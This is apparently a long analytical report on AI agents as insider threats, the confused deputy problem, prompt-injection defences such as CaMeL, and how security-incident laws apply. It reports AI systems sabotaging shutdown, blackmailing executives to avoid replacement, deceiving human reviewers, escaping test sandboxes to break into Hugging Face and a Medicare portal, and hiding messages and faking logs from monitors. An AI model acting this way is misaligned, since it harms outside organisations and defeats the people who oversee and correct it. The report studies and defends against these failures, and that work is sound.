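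Mallah's argument shows what a capable agent could do "in principle", as he puts it, but not that agents do it. He cites a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. This is evidence that a model will act against its operators' control without an attacker. But sabotaging a shutdown is a single conspicuous act, whereas the synthetic insider works slowly and avoids attention.

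The comparison with employees still holds for access. Like an accountant, a company's own AI assistant already works inside the firewall, so the firewall offers little protection against it. Mallah's advice on permissions and records resembles what banks already do with staff who handle money.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

The best-known evidence for the comparison comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*. They placed 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in simulated companies, where the models could read and send emails without approval.

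In the main scenario, the model learns from the company's email that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched the ones they had been given. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

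These rates are a poor guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, where a reader would connect them. They acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use. Some models also seem to have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. This could mean that models behave worse when they believe the stakes are real, in which case tests would underestimate the risk. But a model's statement about what it believes is weak evidence of what determined its behaviour.

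Security companies soon took up the results. Glama (2025), which provides software for AI agents, defined agentic misalignment as a model "intentionally and strategically pursuing an objective" that conflicts with its benign programming. This definition claims more than the experiment can establish. The experiment shows that models under pressure can choose a harmful method without any attacker involved, and that their written reasoning often mentions the threat to their position. It does not settle whether this amounts to intention in the sense that a court or an insider-threat team would use.

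All the models in the study are now old, and more recent cases look different. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents with unrestricted internet access invented identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. To get past the human reviewers, one agent ran several fake accounts and contacted real people to persuade them to run the code. The institute described the deception as a by-product of agents doing what they were told. On that account, an ordinary assignment can be enough to lead an agent to deceive people, even without a grievance or a threat to its existence.

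Critics object that such assignments are hardly ordinary. Scientific American reported on incidents in 2026 involving agents that developers had built to find software flaws and had placed in faulty or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Mitchell, one of the experts quoted, who worried that talk of AI "going rogue" would hide the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, was also concerned about the routes that the agents repeatedly chose. Mitchell's objection is strong where the task was hacking, but weaker for the gym assistant, whose user had asked only for a fitness class.

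### Motive, deterrence and identical copies

If agents cause harm while doing assigned work, they differ from disloyal employees most in motive. Insider-threat teams look for debts, grudges and sudden changes in working hours. An agent has none of these, and the company Tech Jacks Solutions notes that it can carry out thousands of actions in the time a person needs for one. The relevant warning signs for an agent are in its instructions, the obstacles it faces and how its success will be judged. A strict storage limit, for example, makes an agent riskier, and a manager can see that in advance without knowing anything about its loyalty.

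Deterrence also works less well on an AI assistant than on an employee. An accountant who thinks about stealing knows she could lose her job and go to prison. The assistant has no career to protect, and the threat of replacement was part of what led models to blackmail in Anthropic's main scenario. Companies therefore have to rely on preventing and reversing harmful actions, while developers have to rely on training. However, a company can withdraw the assistant's access immediately, without the notice period or dispute that can come with dismissing an employee.

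The largest difference is that many agents can run on the same model. Mallah warns that agents which share a model may fail together, and that the total risk may be orders of magnitude greater than the risk from one agent. Suppose a company has 100 assistants, each with a 1% chance of deleting an important folder when its drive fills up. If the failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance of losing at least one folder, but losing all 100 is practically impossible. If the failures all come from a shared flaw and the assistants meet the same conditions, there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing all 100 folders at once. The average loss is one folder in both cases, but a company can plan for an occasional lost folder much more easily than for losing all 100 together.

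Identical copies also weaken a standard defence against dishonest staff, requiring a second person to approve a payment. If the second reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may find the deletion as sensible as the first copy did. But a company can test a copy of the assistant in the same difficult situation a thousand times before giving it any access, which it couldn't do with a job applicant. Mallah would accept the results only with a check on whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. He also recommends long periods of covert observation under realistic conditions.

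## The confused deputy: from hijacked agents to misaligned ones

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The idea is older than the comparison of agents to insiders, and it doesn't imply disloyalty. Security agencies already explain hijacking this way, so the idea is a natural starting point for arguing that their guidance should cover misaligned agents too.

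### A compiler and a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it a "nearly true story" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used and saved them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file,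 the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote output to a file the user chose was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence. A check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files in SYSX, and a ban on the whole directory would have stopped people who had good reason to write there. He thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for each file.

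A confused deputy therefore needs authority from more than one source, a request from someone with less authority, and no way to tie an act to the authority behind it. It doesn't need an attacker. Hardy never says whether the user wanted to destroy the billing records or was just curious. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, also leaves out motive. In its account, a confused deputy occurs when a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result.

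Tymshare first tried a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and the user's. This was clumsy because some programs needed more than two authorities to choose from, and not all authority concerned files. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and gives permission to use it, so a user who wants output written to a file has to give the compiler the capability for that file. A user who has no capability for the billing records can't pass one on, even if they know the file's name.

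### The assistant as deputy

The office assistant is in the compiler's position when it opens the supplier's email with the hidden line. The supplier cannot delete anything on the company's drive, but it can send text to the assistant, which has permission to delete files there. If the model follows the hidden line, the assistant sends the delete command under its own account, and the file server receives a valid request from an authorised program.

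The two cases differ, though, because the compiler received the kind of input it was meant to receive, a file name, whereas the assistant received an order instead of something to summarise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which calls the confused deputy "the clearest lens" for such failures, adds that a model's decisions are probabilistic and that authority now passes along a chain of people, agents and services. In its worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The credentials are valid, so the payment service pays.

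In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applied Hardy's idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field such as a website's search box, and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far.

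David C therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fix this one. He recommends that they instead limit what a confused model can do, using safeguards that don't rely on a language model. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

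His post is about attacks. He describes a confused deputy as a system that someone coerces into doing something "that benefits the attacker", but Hardy's own user might not have met that condition. His advice on monitoring also assumes an attacker, who will probably need several attempts and so leave a trail of failed tool calls. An assistant that has permission to delete files and decides on its own to delete the contracts may succeed at the first attempt.

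The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the idea in their joint guidance of May 2026. In their scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only when installing it. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then sends carefully worded requests that lead the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity. The agencies call this a confused deputy pattern, which they describe as a low-privileged user manipulating a high-privileged agent.

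The scenario is a slightly muddled example of a confused deputy, because an attacker who "inherits" an agent's privileges through a compromised tool is doing something closer to stealing a login than to tricking the agent into misusing its privileges. The insider who asked an update agent to clear the firewall logs is a clearer example, but the agencies present that case as a behaviour risk.

### From hijacking to misalignment

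Neither David C nor the agencies extend the confused deputy to agents that nobody has manipulated. The argument for doing so would run roughly as follows:

1. Hijacking is a security problem because it turns an agent's authority against its principal's intent.
2. An agent that misuses its authority through its own choice also turns that authority against its principal's intent.
3. A security standard that protects the principal's intent should protect it whatever the cause of the misuse.
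4. Such a standard should therefore cover both hijacked and misaligned agents.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The paper applies this description only to agents that someone has manipulated through injected content, but it fits the assistant that deleted the contracts to save space equally well.

The premise about hijacking is only partly right. Suppose the supplier's hidden line is an instruction to mark an invoice as urgent, and the employee would have marked it urgent anyway. She gets the outcome she wanted, but a security team would still be alarmed that a stranger could give the assistant orders. Unauthorised control seems to be a problem in itself, and it has no obvious counterpart in an agent that nobody controls.

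*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two answers to this question. In one of its examples, a cooking assistant pays for ingredients with a particular card because a recipe website told it to. The paper's discussion treats this as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, but its formal definition allows an agent to follow an instruction from an unauthorised source when the resulting action serves the task. Both positions are defensible, but the argument requires the formal definition because only that one makes the principal's intent decisive.

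The premise about misaligned agents is stronger, and Siu and colleagues support it most directly. They require the instructions behind an agent's actions to come from an authorised source. If an agent copies itself to another server to avoid a shutdown that its principals want, the objective of avoiding shutdown comes from the agent, which has no authority to set its own objectives. That objective is unauthorised in much the same way as an order in a stranger's email. This brings misalignment under access control without any claim that the model is malicious, although their threat model still covers only attackers.

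However, the contracts assistant pursued the employee's objective, not its own, but chose a terrible method. Siu and colleagues judge an action by whether it contributes to the user's task, and deleting the largest folder on the drive does contribute to freeing up space. Read literally, their definition would therefore count the deletion as secure. They could reply that a task has implicit limits, since they count it as a violation when an assistant told to order ingredients also adds a frying pan to the basket. But applying those limits requires working out what the user implicitly authorised. They leave this to an idealised function and acknowledge that implementing it reliably is an open problem.

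The definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* covers one case in which nobody attacks the agent, and applying it doesn't require establishing intent. Suppose the employee isn't allowed to change the retention setting that protects the contracts, but the assistant's account is. She asks for more space, and the assistant switches the setting off. All the conditions hold because she lacks the privilege, the assistant has it, and her request led the assistant to use it, even though she never wanted the setting changed. If she had permission to change it herself, the same act would not count. The classical confused deputy idea extends to a misaligned agent that exceeds its user's rights, but not to one that misuses rights the user already has.

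The premise about standards is too broad. Access rules protect a policy on who may do what, not everything an employee had in mind. A standard that protected intent in general would also cover an assistant that writes a dull letter. CAISI's condition from January 2026, that the behaviour must threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, would exclude the letter but still cover the deleted contracts. With that restriction, the argument is a reasonable case for including misaligned agents in a standard's scope, but it doesn't show that the remedies for confused deputies would work on them.

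### A deputy that isn't confused

Hardy's compiler was meant to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the user's authority, and it failed only because it had no way to specify which authority it was using. A misaligned assistant that could specify this might still choose whichever authority let it finish the task. Asked to free up space, it might use the employee's permissions when those were enough and its own account's when the retention setting got in the way. Making it clearer whose request the assistant is serving would not prevent this.

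Hardy notes in passing that Trojan horses exploit the authority a program receives from the user who runs it. A Trojan horse is a program that appears useful but secretly does something its user would reject. It is a closer comparison for a misaligned agent than the confused deputy is, because its harmful behaviour does not come from confusion. A misaligned agent also uses a person's authority for something that person would not accept, though nobody built the harmful behaviour into the agent on purpose.

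The objection is therefore right that "confused deputy" poorly describes most misaligned agents, but it is a weaker objection to the remedies. Hardy calls Trojan horses the "companion problem" to confused deputies and traces both to the same way of granting access. He claims that KeyKOS, a capability-based system from his own employer, helped with both. Switching hats only works if the program cooperates, but a program can't use a capability that nobody has given it, whatever it is trying to do.

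### Tying each act to the person who asked

The simplest version of this remedy for AI agents comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. Their rule, which David C quotes approvingly, is that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant reading the supplier's email would lose its power to delete files, because the supplier can't delete them, so the hidden line would have no effect. When the assistant is working only from the employee's request, it has her privileges and can still delete the contracts.

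CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the principle in more detail. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing the work between two models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. A hostile email can make this model return the wrong address, but it cannot add a step to the program.

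CaMeL deals with the wrong address by running the program in a special interpreter, which tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, ordinary code checks these tags, also called capabilities, against preset rules. In Willison's example, Bob's address is tagged as coming from an email, so the interpreter sends the message only if the address is already trusted. Otherwise it can prompt the user.

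CaMeL has done well against hijacking. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which agents call other agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with a version that also tracks where text came from across agents. The tracking matters because one agent's data can become another's instructions. In the paper's demonstration, an order hidden in a database of job applicants passed harmlessly through two protected agents, then reached a third as part of its request, and the third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

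The protection can make agents less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, and attackers could still use a fake cookie banner to steer the agent into a harmful branch already in its plan.

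All these results concern outsiders, and the design assumes that the planning model acts in the user's interest. Foerster and colleagues simply describe their planner as "secure". CaMeL guarantees that hostile text cannot rewrite the plan, but this doesn't help if the planner itself chose a harmful step. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists a trusted query and correct rules among CaMeL's assumptions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes filtering the user's prompt instead of trusting it. That could catch a malicious insider, but the employee's request for more space was innocent, so a filter would have no reason to block it.

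CaMeL's rules may still help, because the interpreter applies them to tool calls regardless of why the model made those calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) observes that the rules can block some unsafe actions even when the model's plan has been corrupted. The same should be true when the plan was bad from the start.

### What the office assistant could still do

CaMeL could have stopped the assistant that uploaded a contract to a public conversion website because it couldn't open the file. The contract could carry a tag that named the company's staff as its only permitted readers. A suitable rule would then block the upload because the website isn't on the list, even though the assistant was only trying to be helpful. The interpreter also tracks data that the program derives from other data, so a colleague who can't open the files with pay totals and starting dates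 shouldn't receive the salary that another assistant worked out from them.

Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking misses information that a program reveals by skipping a step. If a program clears a marker only when a balance is low, anyone who later sees the marker still set can tell that the balance was not low. Gaps like this are more worrying with a misaligned planner than with an outsider, because the planner writes the program.

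Whether the assistant can change the retention setting depends on whose authority it uses. If the company limits each action to the permissions of the person who requested it, and the employee isn't allowed to change the setting, the assistant can't change it for her. This only works if the company hasn't also given the assistant a powerful account of its own that it can use instead.

A blocked assistant might then ask another agent to change the setting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and gets it done through an agent that has permission, or by launching a new agent. Here the misaligned assistant is in the position of Hardy's user, and the IT department's agent is the confused deputy. The classical remedy fits well. *Delegation Without Trust* requires the authority for every step to be traceable to a human grant,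 and no human granted authority for this step. Tracking where text came from would not be enough, because Peters-Gill and colleagues' protocol treats instructions from the first agent's planner as trusted.

The original deletion remains possible because the employee has the right to delete the contracts, she asked for more space, and no hostile text was involved. CaMeL's one advantage is that the planner has to write its program before it sees the drive. The program might list the folders by size and delete the largest until the total is below the limit, and a reviewer could spot the problem before anything was deleted.

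Nikolaou and colleagues automated this kind of review. Their software works out the possible paths through a plan, checks them against a set of rules before any tool runs, and returns a failed plan to the model for repair. One of their example rules requires approval before an agent isolates a computer from the network. A company could write a similar rule for deleting contracts, which would apply whether the deletion came from a hidden line, a misread request or a bad shortcut, but someone would have to think of the contracts in advance. A rule covering every folder would avoid this problem. However, the employee would have to approve every deletion, and Willison warns that people who face constant requests for approval start saying yes to everything.

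## Security incidents with no attacker

When an AI office assistant deletes a company's contracts to save space, the company has to decide whether it has had a security incident. It can't decide by looking for an intruder, because nobody attacked the assistant and its permissions were valid. If the company decides it was an incident, a response team normally preserves the logs, cuts off the account involved and looks for further damage, and the company may have to tell a regulator or its customers within a fixed time. Otherwise, the IT help desk restores the folder from a backup, if one exists.

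### The American definition

The usual American definition comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, known as FISMA, which governs the security of federal agencies' systems. Under section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, an incident is an occurrence that meets either of two conditions:

- It "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system.
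- It violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". An acceptable use policy is an organisation's rules on what people may do with its computers.

The same section defines integrity as guarding against "improper" changes or destruction, and confidentiality as preserving "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Both definitions depend on what somebody has allowed, so knowing who held a valid password is not enough to apply them.

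*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) adopts the FISMA definition of an incident for organisations of every kind. It is Revision 3 of SP 800-61, NIST's general manual on incident response. The guide defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence "regardless of cause", including a power failure. The guide covers only adverse cybersecurity events, and an organisation often needs further analysis to tell whether one is an incident.

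The loss of the contracts is plainly an adverse event, but an assessor might doubt that it is a cybersecurity matter, because all seven of the guide's example incidents involve an attacker, such as one who floods a service with traffic, deploys ransomware or commits fraud through phishing emails. The guide also describes detection as finding "possible cybersecurity attacks and compromises". The examples don't narrow the definition, but people under pressure are likely to compare their case with the examples before they read the statutory definition closely.

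### Anthropic's three cases

In its March 2026 reply to CAISI, Anthropic argued that NIST's guidance has no category for a working, uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions and still does harm. The guidance assumes either an outside adversary or a person who deliberately misuses the system. Anthropic pointed to limits in NIST's attack taxonomy and misuse guidelines, and also to its profile on generative AI. The April 2024 draft of that profile named misalignment and badly specified goals as a risk, but the final version three months later left them out.

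Anthropic gave three cases. In the first, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. If 600 emails are from the last month, 200 are from that person and 30 are both, the agent deletes 770 emails instead of 30. In the second case, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a one-to-one calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

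According to Anthropic, the statutory phrase "without lawful authority" does not fit these cases, because the user granted calendar access and the agent used it. Confidentiality, integrity and availability do not cover them well either, since the harm often lies in an action rather than in the state of some data. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review of more than 80 comments, reports that Microsoft's comment to CAISI also held that the definition does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

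The argument that the agent had lawful authority is weaker than it looks because, on a natural reading of the statute, permission to use a tool is not authority to cause harm with it. A payroll clerk has lawful access to her colleagues' bank details, but that doesn't give her lawful authority to publish them. Similarly, the company let its assistant delete files but never authorised the destruction of signed contracts. Anthropic itself claims only that such an agent is "arguably" acting with lawful authority. However, the section does not define the phrase, and the employee who asked for more space could have deleted the folder herself, so a company that wanted to treat the loss as a mishap would have an argument.

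The three cases also differ in strength. The user who lost 770 emails had, read literally, asked for their deletion, so this looks more like an ambiguous instruction than a new kind of harm. The salary case comes close to a loss of confidentiality in the statute's sense if the company had restricted the salaries themselves, but not if it had restricted only the personnel system. The calendar case supports Anthropic best. Nothing was deleted and perhaps nothing secret got out, but the agent sent a message even though the company had barred it from sending any.

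### Acts that break a policy

Anthropic's comment discusses only the first of the statute's two conditions. The second doesn't mention authority or the three security properties, and an occurrence can violate a policy whether a person or a program caused it. If the company requires staff to keep signed contracts for seven years, deleting them after one year is a violation. Switching off the retention setting is probably a violation too, even if the assistant then deletes nothing.

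The agent's use of a calendar message to get around its lack of email access was a violation if the company had a written rule that agents must not contact staff, but not if an administrator had simply never connected the email tool. Anthropic's claim that existing frameworks have no category for these failures is therefore too strong, but the category exists only where an organisation has written a suitable policy in advance.

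A company could close much of the gap by adding one sentence to its acceptable use policy, such as a ban on agents using another route to reach information or functions the company has withheld from them. It might also have to reword rules that begin "Employees must not". But companies would write different rules and so classify the same act differently, making their incident figures hard to compare. Anthropic wants NIST to develop a shared vocabulary partly for this reason, though it accepts that no definition can settle every case in advance.

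A separate part of Anthropic's argument still holds under the second condition. Anthropic observes that the guide's advice on detection is aimed at unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent that works out a salary from files it is allowed to open produces none of these, so the company could have a good definition of an incident and never learn that one had occurred.

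### European definitions

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022, which sets security duties for organisations in important sectors, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on network and information systems. The definition does not require an attacker or depend on whether an action was authorised. An organisation must send its national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and must indicate whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

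The EU's AI Act separately defines a "serious incident", which also doesn't require an attacker but has a much higher threshold of harm. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

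The table applies the American and European definitions to Anthropic's cases and to the deleted contracts. The NIS2 column shows whether each event fits the definition, which covers more events than must be reported.

| Case | US: harm without lawful authority | US: breach of law or policy | NIS2 incident | AI Act serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes 770 emails, user meant 30 | Doubtful, since the user asked for a deletion | Only if a rule protected the emails | Probably | No, unless serious harm follows |
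| Agent without email access sends a message through a calendar invitation | Doubtful, unless the message discloses something | Only if a rule barred the agent from sending messages | Probably not | No |
| Agent works out salaries from files it may open | Arguable, if the company restricted the salaries themselves | Only if a rule covers salaries and not just the personnel system | Probably, if someone not entitled to them learns them | Possibly, if it breaches privacy law |
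| Assistant deletes signed contracts to save space | Arguable, since nobody authorised their loss | Yes, if a retention rule applied | Yes | No, unless serious harm follows |

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. Such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) elsewhere. That wording comes close to describing misaligned behaviour. However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when several of the worst events of 2026 occurred.

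### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. The models got onto the internet anyway, reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

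For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion apart from the intruder's speed and skill. Its staff detected and contained the activity. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident easily meets the first condition in the American definition, because the intruder entered Hugging Face's systems and read data there without authority, even though it was an AI agent trying to pass a test.

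OpenAI's position was odder, because no outsider had attacked it, none of its staff had set out to break into Hugging Face, and it had authorised the test but not the intrusion. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) uses an OpenAI conference talk to reconstruct how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the breach, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". By late August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

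The American definition can cope with OpenAI's side of the event, since the models also compromised parts of the company's own research systems. It was much less clear whether OpenAI had to tell anyone. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds:

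- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, if this leads to death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

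A California State Senate press release had described the bill as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". After uncontrolled models carried out a major cyberattack, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

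The state's answer is more open to question on deception. In a report published after the hearing, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, though KQED and Mission Local both say that the law excludes evaluations. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the state might have reached the same answer on that ground.

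An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. If the agents had taken Californians' personal data, the victim could have been required to disclose the breach while the company whose agents caused it had no duty to report it under SB 53.

A better definition of a security incident would not have solved the whole problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed, or did not act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping from test environments. The American definition includes violations of security policy and imminent threats, so an escape from a test environment would normally count as an incident even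 if the model then did nothing outside it. OpenAI carried on even though it could have recognised these events as incidents.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the law of public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which was written for AI. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta's office calls the events cyber incidents, the complaint calls them losses of control, and OpenAI's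 reply refers to "misaligned model activity". Until the two sides agree on what to count, it will be hard to tell whether 27 or 80 is the right number.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar incident in July, in which its Claude models got out of their test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the evaluations had been set up wrongly. This matters when the operator diagnoses the incident, because an agent that attacks a real company that the test made look like a practice target may be doing what it was told, and then the fault is mainly the tester's. The three organisations were breached either way. Mission Local reports that Meta's systems also gained unauthorised access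 to outside organisations, and that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic or Meta cases either.

In all these events the agents exceeded their permissions, whereas the agents in Anthropic's March comment stayed within theirs. The events so far support the general claim that agents can cause security incidents without being attacked, but they are poor evidence for the narrower claim about "lawful authority". They may also be unrepresentative of what agents do, because an intrusion has an outside victim who may notice and complain, while there is no such victim when an agent quietly works out its colleagues' salaries.

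### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused some of its requests for data, the agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so the case is closer to the gym booking than to the Hugging Face breach.

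Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that the agent's entry was "unauthorised" but that the system had "not been in any way compromised". He was presumably trying to reassure people about their medical records. His remark is hard to defend under the American definition, which doesn't bind Australia but is a useful test. Opening non-public files without authority jeopardises confidentiality, whatever they contain. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, which raises a question about integrity.

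OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI described the event by what it had intended, while the ministers described it by what the portal's owner had allowed. It is easier to check what the owner allowed than what OpenAI intended, because a refused request leaves a record.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, in a review of its models' behaviour that followed the Hugging Face breach. It informed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the access. It emailed a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws, even though OpenAI's own agent had accessed the portal. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, and the prime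 minister, Anthony Albanese, made the news public the following week. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and warned of legal consequences.

Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach in June. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. The government also set up a taskforce to review whether its processes suit incidents involving AI. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures against rogue agents.

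### Changing what operators must report

The summer's events led to several proposals to widen the duty to report, but California had not changed its law by late November 2026. OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53. Engadget reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal incident. It would not cover an agent that escapes from its test environment without breaking into anything, or one that deletes a third party's files without reading them.

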